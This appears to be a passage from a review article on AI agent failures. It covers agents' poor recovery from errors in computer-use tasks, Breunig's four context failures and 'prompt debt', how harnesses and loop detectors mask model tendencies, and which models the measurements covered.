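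Some experiments with newer models do report failures out of a known number of trials, but they use situations designed or selected to cause problems. For example, Kruthof simulated a user who kept asking for changes, and Jain and Vedam chose four software issues because GPT-5.6 Luna almost never solved them. The failure rates in such tests are not estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary work.

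### Getting back to where things went wrong

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, a mistake can change files or settings as well as the history. An agent asked to organize a folder may finish the job but overwrite files that the user wanted to keep. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents return to a sound state after an error.

They began with successful runs and replayed the actions several times, keeping only the runs that worked every time. They then stopped each run partway through, moved the computer away from the state it should have been in, and let the agent continue. They counted a recovery if the screen matched the earlier state and the rest of the original actions, replayed from there, still completed the task. The replay was necessary because settings or files can differ even when two screens look identical.

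Agents rarely restored the earlier state when they continued with the task. A separate recovery procedure raised the success rate more than tenfold, so the agents could often undo the damage but did not try to on their own. But the procedure also received a picture of the state to restore and extra information about it. A working agent would first have to notice the error and work out how far back to go. The test may also miss agents that finish the task without undoing anything.

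In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues took tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, had failed. A language model located the point where each run first went wrong. The researchers then restored an exact earlier state and let the agent try again up to five times. Resuming from just before the error and resuming from a random earlier step both worked better than starting over. The advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts.

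This lets the harness keep the sound part of a run and discard the rest, as an alternative to rewriting the history or starting over. However, it only works if the system can restore earlier states, which many websites and operating systems don't allow. When the agents had to restore the state themselves, they sometimes did it badly and put the run further off course.

### What developers report

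Developers who build agents still describe these problems, although they seldom count them. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, an October talk, traces them to the hope in 2024 that a large enough context window would let developers put everything in it. Windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million, but the extra room also held more errors and irrelevant text. Breunig names four failures:

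| Breunig's term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Context poisoning | An error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it |
| Context distraction | The context grows so long that the model relies on it and neglects its general knowledge |
| Context confusion | Irrelevant information influences the answer |
| Context clash | Tools or pieces of information in the context conflict |

Distraction depends mainly on how long the text is, while the other three depend on what it contains. Poisoning is close to contextual drag. Any of the four could lead an agent to lose the question, though none is quite the same problem.

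Breunig's favorite example of poisoning is from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. A guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink, which is lemonade in this 1996 original but tea in the 2004 remake. The model concluded several times that it needed tea, and spent many hours looking for it. The idea probably came from its training, which would have covered both games. A clean context therefore might not have prevented the first mistake, but the length of the search suggests poisoning.

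Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and Breunig argues that each capability of newer models brings new difficulties for the people who build on them. *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (2026), a talk Breunig gave at QCon San Francisco in November, covers one of these difficulties. "Prompt debt" is the buildup of instructions as developers patch one failure after another, often in stronger and stronger language. The resulting prompt fits an aging model too closely. If a warning against repeated calls stays in the prompt after a new model no longer needs it, the warning could become part of this debt and discourage a useful retry.

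The same abstract says quality declines long before the context window is full. It proposes shortening the history, offering only the tools a task needs, and moving material into a separate environment where the agent can look it up. It also warns that each fix has drawbacks, which sometimes outweigh its benefits.

Some of these methods are now routine. LangChain's *New context engineering challenges in late 2026* (2026), written by the chief executive of a company that sells software for building agents, lists summarizing long conversations and storing large tool results outside the context among the standard solutions. It also describes two unsolved problems with agents that pursue a broad goal for a long time. They tend to repeat themselves instead of trying new experiments, and they are difficult to keep consistent. These agents repeat ideas, so a harness that looks for identical tool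 calls would not catch the repetition.

The compaction in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's option to clear old tool results both help with the size of the context window and the cost of filling it, so their existence doesn't show that current models loop. Because of these features, though, two users of the same model may give it very different histories.

### The model and its harness

A good result with a modern harness depends on both the model and the harness. METR first tries a new model on a small set of tasks, where it chooses a suitable harness, such as Codex, Claude Code or a simple ReAct loop, and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. It then runs the larger set of tasks that produces the score. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it probably removes some of the loops that a less careful developer would see.

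*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes OpenDev, a harness that can intervene at several points in each turn. It first checks how much room is left in the context window and reduces older observations if necessary. The model can then optionally think and criticize its own plan before it acts. The tools check for out-of-date file reads, cut off very long output and stop commands that run too long.

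OpenDev can also give part of the work to a subagent, a second copy of the agent with its own instructions and a limited set of tools. Each subagent starts with an empty message history. If it fails ten times and returns only a result, the main agent never reads the failed attempts, so it can't copy them. The harness prevents the copying in this case, but the model may be just as likely as before to copy mistakes that are in its history.

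Loop detectors also hide the same tendency. When a harness blocks repeated calls before they run, as in the test by Chen and colleagues, a log of executed calls shows no problem, even if the model requests repeats as often as before.

A problem with how the run is set up can also be mistaken for a problem with the model. Renor's agents that kept resubmitting a finished repair looked stuck, but ending the run after the first submission would have removed the loop without any change to the model.

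To measure how much of the problem remains in a model, researchers would have to run it on the same tasks with several harnesses, including a plain one that keeps the whole history and blocks nothing. They would have to count every call the model requests, even those the harness doesn't run, and separate useless repeats from sensible ones, such as retrying a server that was briefly overloaded.

### Measurements that stop at smaller or older models

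The most detailed evidence on causes comes from models much weaker than today's strongest. Many of the methods require exact token probabilities or access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely provide for their strongest models. Other methods are expensive because they need hundreds of long runs.

| Measurement | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|
| Change in the probability of repeating a failed tool call | Open models of up to 70 billion parameters |
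| Describing or banning a failed call during a live task | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Swapping the task description while the model works | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B |
| Influence of the question on written reasoning | Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, with 13 billion parameters |
| Separate effects of length and earlier errors at turn 100 | Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and other models of 2025 |
| Stating only the goal before each action | Llama-3.1-8B |
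| Asking a model to disregard false claims | Open models of up to 14 billion parameters |

Researchers have tested stronger models on a few of these failures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy when they read one wrong draft. Claude Opus 4.1 still looped on a few problems designed to provoke loops, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted somewhat after taking over a run in which another agent had been drifting. Newer models have since replaced these, and none of the experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.
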